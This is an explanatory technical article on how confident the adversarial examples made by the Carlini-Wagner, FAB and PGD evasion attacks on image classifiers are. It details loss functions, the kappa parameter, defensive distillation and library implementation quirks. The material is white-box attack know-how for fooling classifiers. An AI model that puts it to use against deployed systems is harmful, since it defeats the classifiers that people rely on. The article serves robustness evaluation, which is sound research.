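# The confidence of adversarial examples under the Carlini-Wagner, FAB and PGD attacks

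## Adversarial examples, margins and what confidence means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph, and the changes to its pixel values are too small for a viewer to notice. Battista Biggio and colleagues published such attacks in 2013, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them for deep neural networks in 2014. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts them as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input of a trained model but not the model itself.

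A classifier outputs a probability for every class as well as a label, and these probabilities vary widely across adversarial examples. For some, the classifier assigns nearly equal probabilities to the right class and a wrong one, while for others it assigns 99.99% to the wrong class. Much of this difference comes from the algorithm that made the example, and three widely used algorithms, the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), FAB and PGD, differ in the confidence of the examples they produce. Comparing them requires precise definitions of a "confident" prediction and a "slight" change to the input.

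### From logits to confidence

For each input x, a classifier with K classes computes K raw scores, its logits z_1 to z_K. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Confidence is the softmax probability of the predicted class, which for a successful attack is the wrong class. The softmax formula does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found that most conventionally trained image classifiers are far too confident in their errors.

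Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, as Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) note in *ADS-C*, so confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the winning class's term gives the version that *SoC* (2026) uses, in which the winner's confidence is 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(-gap) over the other K-1 classes), where each gap is the winning logit minus that class's logit. With two classes there is only one gap, and the formula reduces to the sigmoid of the logit difference, as *Probability Bounding* (2025) shows.

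With K > 2 classes, the gap between the top two logits bounds the confidence but does not determine it. If the gap is m, the confidence lies between 1/(1 + (K-1)e^(-m)) and 1/(1 + e^(-m)). It equals the lower bound when every other class trails the top class by exactly m, and approaches the upper bound as the logits of all classes except the top two fall far below the top logit.

| Lead m (logits) | Lowest confidence, K = 10 | Lowest confidence, K = 1,000 | Upper limit, any K |
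|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.007 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.129 | 0.993 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.749 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.957 | 0.99995 |

A five-logit lead all but guarantees high confidence with ten classes, but guarantees very little with a thousand. Conversely, if the confidence p is at least one half, the lead is between ln(p/(1-p)) and ln(p/(1-p)) + ln(K-1), where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, these bounds are 2.2 logits apart, so a confidence of 0.90 means a lead between 2.2 and 4.4 logits.

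At the high end, confidence gives little information about the size of the lead. Ullah and Khojasteh measured leads on clean images for a standard network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The 10th percentile was 3.9 logits, the median 14.4 and the 90th percentile 21.0. The median confidence was above 0.99999, so half of the images have nearly the same confidence even though their leads range from 14 logits to more than 21. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the median lead was 5.5 and the median confidence 0.994. With a hundred classes, a lead of 5.5 can give a confidence anywhere from 0.71 to 0.996. The measured confidence is near the top of that range, which suggests that on a typical image most of the classes are far behind the top one.

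### The adversarial margin

Logits give a better scale for errors. For an input whose true class is y, the adversarial margin M is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of y. M is negative when the input is classified correctly and positive when the attack has succeeded. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where M equals zero.

The margin is a difference of raw scores and can take any value, while the confidence is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The margin also measures the wrong class's lead over the true class, whereas the conversion above uses its lead over the runner-up. These leads are equal when the true class comes second, which is always the case with only two classes. When another wrong class comes second, the margin is larger than the lead over the runner-up, and only the conversion's upper limit still holds. For example, with ten classes and a margin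 of 5, the confidence would be 0.11 if all nine wrong classes were tied, below the conversion's lower limit of 0.94.

The probability of the true class is not a substitute for the margin. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives two example outputs. In the first, each of the K classes has a probability of about 1/K, and the true class is slightly ahead. In the second, the true class has a probability just under 0.5 and a single wrong class has one just over 0.5. With ten classes, the true class has a probability of about 0.10 in the correct classification and about 0.50 in the error. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, so an attack that maximises it would pick the first output over the second and miss the error.

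### How large a change, and who can make it

The size of a perturbation δ, the list of changes to the individual pixel values, is usually measured with a norm. Each pixel value is on a scale from 0 to 1. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. A stated size is only meaningful if the norm is also given, because the same perturbation can have very different sizes under the two norms. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and changing every one of them by 8/255 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.031 and an l2 norm of 1.74. An l2 norm of 0.5 could come from changing one value by 0.5 or all of them by 0.009.

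The budget, epsilon, is the largest perturbation an attack may use in the stated norm. Typical budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) quotes the robustness of its CIFAR-10 test models at these two values. Under any norm, the changed pixels must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

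A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, so it generally needs a larger change to the input than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ran their l2 attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The average l2 change it needed was 1.36 for the easiest target class for each image, 1.76 for a random target and 2.60 for the hardest.

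CW, FAB and PGD are all white-box attacks in their usual form. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Full access includes gradients, so a white-box attacker can compute how fast each logit rises or falls with each pixel value, using the same calculation that trains the network, and then change the pixel values accordingly. Few real attackers have this much access, but NIST studies this case because it tests a system against the worst adversary.

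### Two optimisation problems

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for an adversarial example as a trade-off between a strong error and a small perturbation, because a stronger error requires a larger perturbation. Attacks look for either the smallest perturbation that causes the required error or the strongest error within a perturbation limit.

| | Minimum-norm attack | Fixed-budget attack |
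|---|---|---|
| Objective | minimise ‖δ‖ | maximise M(x + δ) |
| Condition | M(x + δ) > 0 | ‖δ‖ ≤ epsilon |
| Pixel values | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| Ideal result | the smallest change that causes an error | the strongest error within the budget |

CW with its default setting and FAB belong in the left column, PGD in the right. Many fixed-budget attacks maximise a substitute for M, often cross-entropy. The minimum-norm problem on the left has no exact solution, because its best point lies on the boundary, where M is zero and the input is not yet misclassified. Implementations therefore require the result to be slightly past the boundary. In *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019) do this by adding a small offset to the condition. They also consider the minimum-norm problem much harder than the fixed-budget one,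 because the classifier, a non-convex function, is in the condition rather than the objective.

The names for these attack families are confusing. Zhang and colleagues call minimum-norm attacks "zero-confidence" attacks, although it is the margin that is zero on the boundary; the confidence there is 0.5 with two classes and between 0.10 and 0.50 with ten. Pintor and colleagues call fixed-budget attacks "maximum-confidence", meaning confidence in the wrong class. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the same family "minimum-confidence", meaning confidence in the true class. *AttackBench* uses "confidence value" for the logit. "High-confidence attacks" can therefore refer to a probability or a raw score, depending on the paper.

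### The confidence profile

An attack's confidence profile on a model is the distribution of confidence, or of adversarial margin, across the attack's successful attempts on many inputs. The profile excludes failed attempts because they have no wrong class whose confidence one could record.

Measuring confidence only on successful adversarial examples can mislead. A fixed-budget attack fails on every input whose boundary lies beyond the budget, so its confidence profile leaves out the hardest inputs, while a minimum-norm attack with no cap on size can include them. Carlini and Wagner's tables show the same effect with distances. Against the hardest target class on MNIST, one version of their attack needed an average l2 change of 2.93 but succeeded 18% of the time, while another needed 6.03 and succeeded 100% of the time. Averages over successes compare attacks fairly only when the success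 rates are similar or the inputs are the same.

The profile should exclude inputs that the model misclassifies before any attack, because their confidence reflects an ordinary mistake by the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines the success rate as the share of inputs that end up misclassified with a perturbation no larger than epsilon, so these inputs count as successes with no perturbation at all.

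### Distance, slope and two invented models

The boundary distance r is the size of the smallest change that takes an input to the decision boundary. In general, nobody can compute r exactly for a deep network, so the result of a minimum-norm attack serves as an upper bound. The slope s is the number of logits by which the margin rises per unit of perturbation in the steepest direction. If s stays constant on the way to the boundary, r is the true class's lead on the clean input divided by s. Pintor and colleagues' attack uses this quotient to estimate r. The quotient is exact for a linear classifier, and *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives it as the difference between two logits divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

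A large gap between a network's top two logits does not necessarily mean that the decision boundary is far away. Multiplying all the logits by 100 pushes the confidences to nearly 1 but leaves every prediction and the boundary unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found a similar effect in defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by 100 and then removes the division. The average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. The average l2 change that their attack needed for a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is not negligible, but the change needed less than doubled while the logits grew 83-fold.

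Within a single model, the link between an input's lead and its distance from the boundary can be much stronger. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated these distances for a range of robust models, which are trained to resist adversarial examples. In all but two of the models, inputs with larger leads also tended to lie farther from the boundary, with correlations of up to 0.86.

Two hypothetical linear models, each with two classes, illustrate this numerically. The example measures perturbations in the l2 norm, with a budget of 0.5, and ignores pixel limits. Model A represents a standard model, trained only on ordinary data, and Model B represents a robust one.

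| | Model A (standard) | Model B (robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean lead of the true class | 8 logits | 2 logits |
| Clean confidence | 0.9997 | 0.881 |
| Slope s | 40 logits per unit | 5 logits per unit |
| Boundary distance r | 0.2 | 0.4 |

After a perturbation of size d in the steepest direction, the adversarial margin is 40(d - 0.2) in model A and 5(d - 0.4) in model B. Model A's lead on the clean input is four times model B's, but its boundary is half as far away. Kalita and Singh (2026) prove more generally, in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, that a label can change only if the clean lead is at most √2 times the distance that the logit vector moves. If model A's two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions, this inequality rules out any label change for perturbations smaller than 0.2, which is exactly the model's boundary distance.

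The numbers are illustrative rather than measured on a real network, but model A's lead is close to the median clean lead of 8.3 logits that Ullah and Khojasteh found on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset. Model B's modest confidence is based on a comparison by Grabinski and colleagues of 71 robust models with standard counterparts, in which the robust models were generally less confident even on clean images. The straight line is a simplification, partly supported by Carlini and Wagner, who found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly along the path from a clean image to the adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did not check the slope beyond the adversarial example, where a fixed-budget attack keeps going.

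## The Carlini-Wagner attack and its confidence parameter

Carlini and Wagner wrote their attack in 2016 to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded on every test image, with or without the defence. It has versions for the l2 norm, the l-infinity norm and the l0 norm, which counts changed pixels. The l2 version matters most because the l0 version runs it as an inner step and Carlini (2016) recommends it in the published code, *l2_attack.py*, as the primary attack for evaluating defences. The attacker can set its parameter kappa to require a particular lead in logits, which makes the confidence roughly predictable.

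### Defensive distillation

In defensive distillation, the defender first trains a "teacher" network whose softmax divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature. The defender then relabels the training images with the teacher's output probabilities, so a handwritten seven might be labelled 80% seven and 20% one. The defender trains a second network of the same size on these soft labels, again dividing the logits by T, and sets T back to 1 when using this second network.

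Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why distillation inflates the logits. Training rewards the network for giving the right class a probability close to 1. Since the softmax receives the logits divided by T, the network learns logits about T times larger to produce the same probabilities. After training, the division is removed but the logits stay large, which accounts for the jump from 5.8 to 482 at T = 100.

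With logits of that size and ten classes, the softmax gives the predicted class a probability of 1 - 9ε and every other class ε, where ε is often so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient of the softmax output then also rounds to zero, so an attack that uses it has no direction to move in, even if an adversarial example is close by.

Carlini and Wagner confirmed this by repairing an older attack, which changes as few pixels as possible and which distillation had reduced to a 0.45% success rate. They divided the logits by T again before the softmax and simplified the rule for choosing pixels, which raised the success rate to 96.4%, with 4.7% of the pixels changed on average. The repaired attack succeeded less often on an ordinary network (86%), but they warn that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had designed the changes for distilled networks. Even with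 the division, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, still fails on distilled networks, and they could not explain why.

Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack avoids the problem because it uses the logits directly. They trained distilled networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (-0.05) between the temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example. The success rate of the older attack had fallen from 91% to 0.5% over the same temperature range.

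### A penalty in place of a constraint

The attack starts from the minimum-norm problem with a chosen target class t: find the smallest δ for which the classifier labels x + δ as t. Gradient methods handle this condition badly, because the predicted label is a highly non-linear function of the input. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the label is t, and they add f to the objective as a penalty:

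minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets how much a fall in f is worth in squared distance. For a suitable c, the solution is the same as that of the original problem. Their choice of f is

f(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of z_i(x') - z_t(x'), -κ )

where z_i is the logit of class i and κ is kappa. The difference inside is the amount by which the target class trails its strongest competitor. It becomes negative once the target is ahead. The outer maximum keeps f from falling below -κ, so a lead of more than κ logits earns no further reward. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main experiments. They raised it to make examples fool other networks too, and later attackers raised it to get past detectors.

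For one image, the published code works as follows:

1. It rewrites the image in terms of a new variable w, which can take any value.
2. It sets c to 0.001 and runs 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, on w.
3. After every step it checks whether the target class leads by κ, and it keeps the closest image that passes.
4. If no image has passed, it multiplies c by ten and starts again. After the first success, it tries values of c halfway between the largest that failed and the smallest that worked.
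5. After nine values of c, it returns the closest passing image from all the runs.

The attack keeps pixels valid by setting each one to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any value of the variable w. Clipping the pixels after every step would also keep them valid, but it interferes with optimisers that use momentum. Clipping inside the objective avoids that problem but creates flat regions where the search can get stuck. With the best loss, the choice between these methods made little difference. For the easiest target class on MNIST, the average distance was 1.94 with tanh, 1.95 with clipping after each step and 2.18 with clipping inside the objective. The choice of optimiser did not affect quality, but Adam was much faster than the two other kinds of gradient descent that Carlini and Wagner tried.

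The search over c matters more. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. A large c makes the first steps greedy, meaning that they reduce f as fast as possible, almost regardless of how much distance they add. Using the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

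Stored images allow only 256 levels per pixel value, while the optimiser works with continuous numbers. An example with κ = 0 is misclassified by a very small margin, so rounding can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting successes and, where necessary, repaired them by adjusting one pixel at a time. The l2 code returns unrounded values, so anyone who saves its output as ordinary image files should recheck the labels.

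### Why the loss uses logits

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on 1,000 random instances, with 20 search steps for c. The table gives the average l2 distance on MNIST for four of them, with the success rate in brackets. The distances are larger than those in the paper's final results, so the ranking is more informative than the values.

| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
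|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of logits (chosen) | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Difference of probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |

Carlini and Wagner report a factor of three between the best and worst losses and call cross-entropy, which earlier work had favoured, the worst. Their numbers support the factor of three better than the ranking of cross-entropy. Cross-entropy succeeded every time and needed 25% to 29% more distance than the logit loss. The two losses built directly on probabilities did much worse, needing up to 2.6 times the distance for the easiest target and failing many times. These failures also explain their low averages for the hardest target.

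Carlini and Wagner's explanation concerns c. Near a clean image, the target's probability is almost zero and barely changes with the input. They measured an average gradient of 2^-20 there, compared with one half at the closest adversarial example. Moving the image at all therefore requires a very large c, which averaged a million for the last loss in the table. A few steps later, the gradient has grown by a factor of about 500,000, and the loss multiplied by the same c far outweighs the distance term. The target's logit rises much more evenly, so a single c can suit the whole path.

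This argument fits the probability losses well, but Carlini and Wagner also apply it to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. With two classes, the cross-entropy for the target is ln(1 + e^(-m)), where m is the target's lead. Its slope is close to -1 on a confidently classified clean image, so the attack starts with a large gradient. The slope is -½ at the boundary and shrinks towards zero as m grows, without reaching it.

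Cross-entropy therefore always rewards a more confident error, and c determines where the attack stops. On model A, the hypothetical standard model with slope 40 and boundary distance 0.2, a cross-entropy attack ends exactly on the boundary if c is 0.02 and at a lead of 2.6 logits if c is 0.2. An attack using the logit loss with κ = 0 ends on the boundary for both values of c, because this loss gives no reward for going further.

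### Kappa as a floor and a ceiling

Linear models make the effect of kappa easy to calculate. A perturbation of size d in the steepest direction gives the wrong class a lead of s(d - r), where s is the slope and r the boundary distance. The attack then minimises

d² + c · max( -s(d - r), -κ )

While the lead is below κ, a small increase in d raises the first term at a rate of 2d and lowers the second at a rate of cs. The attack moves outward as long as cs is greater than 2d. Once the lead passes κ, the second term is constant, and only the squared distance is left to pull the image back. If c is large enough, the minimum is exactly where the lead equals κ:

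d* = r + κ/s, provided that c ≥ 2d*/s

Kappa sets both the minimum and the maximum lead of the adversarial class. The attack raises the lead until it reaches kappa, then stops because a larger lead would increase the distance without improving the rest of the objective. Model B, the hypothetical robust model, has a slope of 5 and a boundary distance of 0.4.

| | Model A (standard) | Model B (robust) |
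|---|---|---|
| κ = 0: distance | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| κ = 0: smallest c that works | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| κ = 0: confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| κ = 5: distance | 0.325 | 1.4 |
| κ = 5: smallest c that works | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| κ = 5: confidence | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The confidences are identical for the two models because the attacker chose them, so the models differ only in the distances. Going from κ = 0 to κ = 5 adds 0.125 to the perturbation on model A and 1.0 on model B, which brings the perturbation on model B to nearly three times the budget of 0.5. The largest κ that fits within that budget is 12 on model A and 0.5 on model B. A converged CW attack thus has a very narrow confidence profile on a two-class model. The attacker sets the position of this profile through κ, and the perturbation needed to reach it depends on the model's robustness.

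The table also shows why the code searches for c on every image. The two models need values of c that differ by a factor of 16 at κ = 0 and about 34 at κ = 5. On model B with κ = 0, the nine trials would be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.156 and 0.184. The first three fail, the next four succeed, 0.156 is slightly too small and 0.184 succeeds. In a linear model, all the successful values give the same example, so the later trials don't improve on the first success. On a real network, later trials can find a closer example, because a large c can send the search in a wasteful direction.

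With more than two classes, a given κ allows a range of confidences. In a targeted attack, the target class's lead is measured against the strongest other class, so the softmax bounds apply directly. For example, κ = 5 nearly guarantees a confident error with ten classes, but not with a thousand.

The untargeted option in Carlini's code gives less control over confidence. It compares the true class with the best wrong class, so kappa sets only the adversarial margin, and the confidence can stay low if several wrong classes have similarly high logits.

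### When the attack falls short of kappa

The clustering at κ depends on c being large enough and the optimiser running long enough to converge. Suppose an attacker sets κ = 5 on model A but uses c = 0.013, which is below the required 0.016. The image settles at a distance of 0.26, where the classifier assigns the wrong class a confidence of 0.92, but that class leads by only 2.4 logits, less than half the requested lead.

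Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, attacked two-class networks that detect whether someone has manipulated a photograph, for instance by resizing it or smoothing it with a median filter. Using the CW attack from the Foolbox library, they found that the wrong class's lead did not always equal kappa and depended on the number of iterations and other settings. They added a rule that an image counts as adversarial only if the wrong class leads by more than the requested amount. The attacks still exceeded the requested lead on the attacked network in all or nearly all cases.

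A high lead can nevertheless require a much larger perturbation. Li and colleagues measured image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which a drop of 6 decibels means a perturbation about twice as large. On VGGnet, a general-purpose image network that they had trained to detect median filtering, the ratio fell from 69.1 decibels at a required lead of 0 to 54.6 at 12 logits and 48.1 at 13. In pixel values, the thirteenth logit enlarged the perturbation by roughly 16 times as much as each of the first twelve did on average. On BSnet, a smaller network designed for forensics, the increase per logit was only about 60% greater from 80 to 100 logits than over the first 50. The formula r + κ/s has a constant slope, so it would be a fair approximation for BSnet but would badly underestimate the distance that VGGnet requires at the top of its range.

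Implementations differ in how they treat an adversarial example whose confidence is below κ. Carlini's code subtracts κ from the target's logit before it checks the label, so an example with a lead of 2.4 fails the test for κ = 5, and the search moves on to a larger c. torchattacks, a library for the PyTorch framework, accepts any misclassified image regardless of κ and returns the closest one it finds. To save time, it also fixes c at 1 instead of searching for a value, and it takes 50 steps by default, compared with as many as 90,000 in Carlini's code.

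This difference nearly cancels the effect of κ in torchattacks. Before the image first crosses the boundary, the loss has the same gradient for κ = 0 and κ = 5, so both settings follow the same path. After the crossing, κ = 5 moves the image farther out, but the library does not replace a closer misclassified image with a more distant one. It therefore usually returns the first misclassified image on the path, and how far that image lies past the boundary depends largely on the step size. A single Adam step at the default rate can move a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.28 in l2 norm, which is more than model A's boundary distance. If raising κ in this library barely changes the confidence, the cause may be the selection rule rather than a property of the model.

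A few other details of the code can distort a confidence profile:

- When Carlini's code finds no passing example, it returns a uniform grey image without a warning. In the same situation torchattacks returns the clean image. Neither belongs in an average over successful attacks.
- In torchattacks, a pixel that is exactly black or white corresponds to an infinite w, where the gradient is zero, so the attack can never change it. This is a serious restriction on MNIST, where most of each image is black. Carlini's code shrinks the pixel range very slightly to avoid it.
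- Carlini (2016), in *nn robust attacks*, the instructions for the published code, asks for a model that returns its outputs without the softmax. If a user passes in probabilities by mistake, no lead can exceed 1, and every attack with κ = 5 fails.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* notes that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has validated against the original code. CW also takes a long time to run, so users are tempted to cut the search short. *AttackBench* limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network, far below the usual CW defaults, and that limit covered both the search for c and the optimisation. No CW implementation made the top five for the l2 norm. This is evidence against CW as a quick attack, but it does not show how close CW's examples come to the boundary when the attack runs in full.

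An experimenter can record the lead of every returned image and report the distribution of leads next to the requested kappa, along with the share of images whose lead fell short of it.

### The same kappa on differently scaled models

Kappa is measured in logits, whose scale varies from one network to the next. Defensive distillation is the extreme case. Multiplying model A's logits by 100 leaves its boundary distance at 0.2 but raises its slope from 40 to 4,000. An attack with κ = 5 then stops at a distance of 0.20125, less than 1% past the boundary, whereas on the original model it stopped at 0.325, more than 60% past it. The confidence is 0.993 in both cases. To reach 0.325 on the scaled model, the attacker would need κ = 500, which would make the confidence indistinguishable from 1.

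The smallest c at which the attack succeeds also changes, falling from 0.01 to 0.0001 at κ = 0. This is below the starting value in Carlini's code, so the first trial would succeed and the search would only try smaller values from there.

The distilled network's logits were about 83 times as large as the ordinary network's. If the gaps between logits grew in the same proportion, κ = 5 on the ordinary network would correspond to about κ = 415 on the distilled one. This conversion is rough because distillation also changed the boundary distances somewhat, and the distilled network's logits varied greatly between images, with a mean of 482 and a standard deviation of 457.

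Ordinary networks can differ a lot as well. In the median-filtering experiments of Li and colleagues, a lead of 13 logits on VGGnet left image quality about the same (48.1 decibels) as a lead of 80 on BSnet (47.8 decibels), although both networks had learned the same task from the same collection of photographs. A comparison at κ = 13 would have been at the high-distortion end of VGGnet's range but only a small part of the way along BSnet's. Li and colleagues instead chose a separate range of leads for each network and set the maximum by how much distortion they were willing to accept.

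## FAB, an attack that returns points on the decision boundary

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, always aims for a lead of zero for the wrong class and has no equivalent of kappa, which sets that lead in CW. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed it to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It works in the l2 norm, the l-infinity norm and the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. FAB estimates where the boundary is and moves directly to it, rather than approaching it in thousands of small steps as CW does.

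### Jumping to the nearest boundary

Let y be the true class and x' the point that the attack has reached, which at the start is the clean image x. One round of FAB goes as follows:

1. FAB computes every logit at x' and its gradient. For each wrong class l, it approximates the lead of l over y by a linear function of the input. The points where this function is zero form a plane, which stands in for the boundary between l and y.
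2. It picks the wrong class whose plane is nearest to x'.
3. It finds the point on that plane closest to x' and the point on it closest to x, allowing only valid images.
4. It overshoots both points slightly and moves to a weighted average of the two.
5. If the network now gives a wrong label, FAB records the point, provided it is the closest so far. It then moves a tenth of the way back towards x and starts the next round there.

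The distance in step 2 is

d_l = |z_l(x') - z_y(x')| / ‖∇z_l(x') - ∇z_y(x')‖_q

where z_l is the logit of class l and ∇ denotes the gradient. The value of q is 2 for l2 perturbations, 1 for l-infinity and infinity for l1. This is the familiar quotient of lead and slope, worked out separately for each wrong class. The nearest class need not have the second-largest logit. A class that trails by 4 logits with a slope of 20 is 0.2 away, while one that trails by 6 with a slope of 60 is only 0.1 away.

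The move in step 4 is

new x' = clip[ (1 - α)(x' + ηδ) + α(x + ηδ_0) ]

Here δ is the step from x' to its closest point on the plane, δ_0 is the same step for the clean image, and clipping keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. The factor η is 1.05 in Croce and Hein's MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, which makes both steps 5% longer than needed to reach the plane and helps the attack cross the real boundary. The weight α is ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ_0‖), capped at 0.1. It is small when x' is close to the plane, because the linear approximation holds near x' and may be wrong near the clean image.

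The pixel limits complicate step 3 because some pixels reach black or white before the image reaches the plane, so the others have to change more. FAB solves this problem exactly, in about the time it takes to sort the pixel values. If no valid image lies on the plane, FAB uses the valid image closest to it.

The weight α and the backward step keep the perturbation small. Suppose that on model A, the hypothetical standard model with slope 40 and boundary distance 0.2, the attack has moved 0.18 towards the boundary and 0.15 sideways, in a direction that does not affect the margin. Going straight to the boundary from there gives a perturbation of size 0.25. Ignoring the overshoot, FAB's first round gives 0.242, because it mixes in 9% of the clean image's own projection. Each later round removes 18% of the remaining sideways part. After ten rounds the size is 0.201, compared with 0.208 if the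 attack used the backward step but set α = 0. Croce and Hein also found that, on a robust MNIST model, the attack with α fixed at 0 was weaker than the full version with the same number of restarts.

Each restart begins at a random point around the clean image, half as far from it as the best adversarial example found so far. Croce and Hein ran 100 rounds per start and up to 100 starts.

### The final search on model A

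Model A is linear, so the plane FAB uses to approximate the decision boundary is the true boundary. In the first round x' and x are the same point, and the 5% overshoot moves that point to 0.21 instead of 0.2.

| Stage | Distance from clean image | Wrong class's lead | Wrong class's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | -8 | 0.0003 |
| First round | 0.21 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Backward step | 0.189 | -0.44 | 0.39 |
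| Second round | 0.2010 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Final search | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |

The second round overshoots less because it starts only 0.011 from the boundary. Later rounds settle at about 0.2017, so the second one remains the best.

After the last round, FAB searches the straight line between the clean image x and the closest misclassified point, x_out. Let M_out and M_0 be the wrong class's lead at x_out and at x, so that M_out is positive and M_0 negative. If the lead changes linearly along the line, it is zero at

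x* = x_out - (x_out - x) · M_out / (M_out - M_0)

FAB applies this formula three times. After each step, the new point replaces x_out if the network misclassifies it and x otherwise, which narrows the interval containing the boundary. On model A, starting from the first-round point, the formula moves the point 0.4 / 8.4, or 4.8%, of the way back to x, from 0.21 to exactly 0.2.

In Croce and Hein's paper, the denominator has a plus sign both times the formula appears. With the plus, the fraction would be 0.4 / (0.4 - 8), which is negative, and the search would move outward to 0.221, where the lead would be 0.84 logits. The plus must be a misprint, because Croce and Hein present the formula as the exact solution for a linear classifier, and it is exact only with a minus sign.

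### A confidence profile with a spike at zero

When FAB converges, its adversarial examples have a margin of zero on every model. Model A has a clean confidence of 0.9997 and model B, the hypothetical robust model, has 0.881, but FAB's examples have a confidence of 0.5 on both. The attack removes nearly all information about how certain the model was. Croce and Hein report distances and success rates but not confidences, so these confidence values follow from the algorithm and not from their measurements.

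On real networks the spike has some width, partly because the final search can stop short of the boundary when the lead is not linear. If the lead rises by 40 logits per unit on average between the clean image and the boundary, as on model A, but by only 20 per unit close to the boundary, each step of the search removes about half of the remaining overshoot. Starting from 0.21, three steps reduce the lead from 0.2 logits to 0.024, which gives a confidence of 0.506.

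With more than two classes, confidence varies even at a margin of exactly zero, because the two tied classes split only the probability that the other classes don't take. If the third class trails them by 2 logits and the rest are negligible, the confidence is 0.47, and it falls to 0.38 if the third class trails by only half a logit. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) describes adversarial examples on a thousand-class network whose confidence depends almost entirely on two classes, and notes that an attack involving more classes can lower the confidence further.

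Rounding adds further variation when images are saved, because it shifts each pixel value by up to 1/510. If these shifts are unrelated to the gradient, they typically raise or lower the margin on model A by about 0.045 logits. This changes the confidence by only about one percentage point, but it would return roughly half of the saved images to the correct label. Rounding can also undo a CW attack with κ = 0.

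The choice of FAB implementation can widen the spike much more. Croce and Hein refer users of their code to an optimised version in the AdverTorch library. That version, which Croce (2019) published as *fast adaptive boundary*, leaves out the final search. So do the versions in torchattacks and *fab base*, a copy of the FAB code from AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing robustness. These versions return the closest misclassified point found during the rounds. On model A, that point is 0.2010 after two or more rounds and 0.21 after one.

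On a linear model, the leftover lead is proportional to the clean lead. It is 5% of the clean lead after one round and 0.5% after two, or 0.4 and 0.04 logits on model A and 0.1 and 0.01 on model B. The overshoot therefore makes the profile depend slightly on the model's original certainty. This dependence is stronger with η = 1.3, which Croce and Hein used on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection. With that setting, the first round on model A would end at a distance of 0.26, with a lead of 2.4 logits and a confidence of 0.92.

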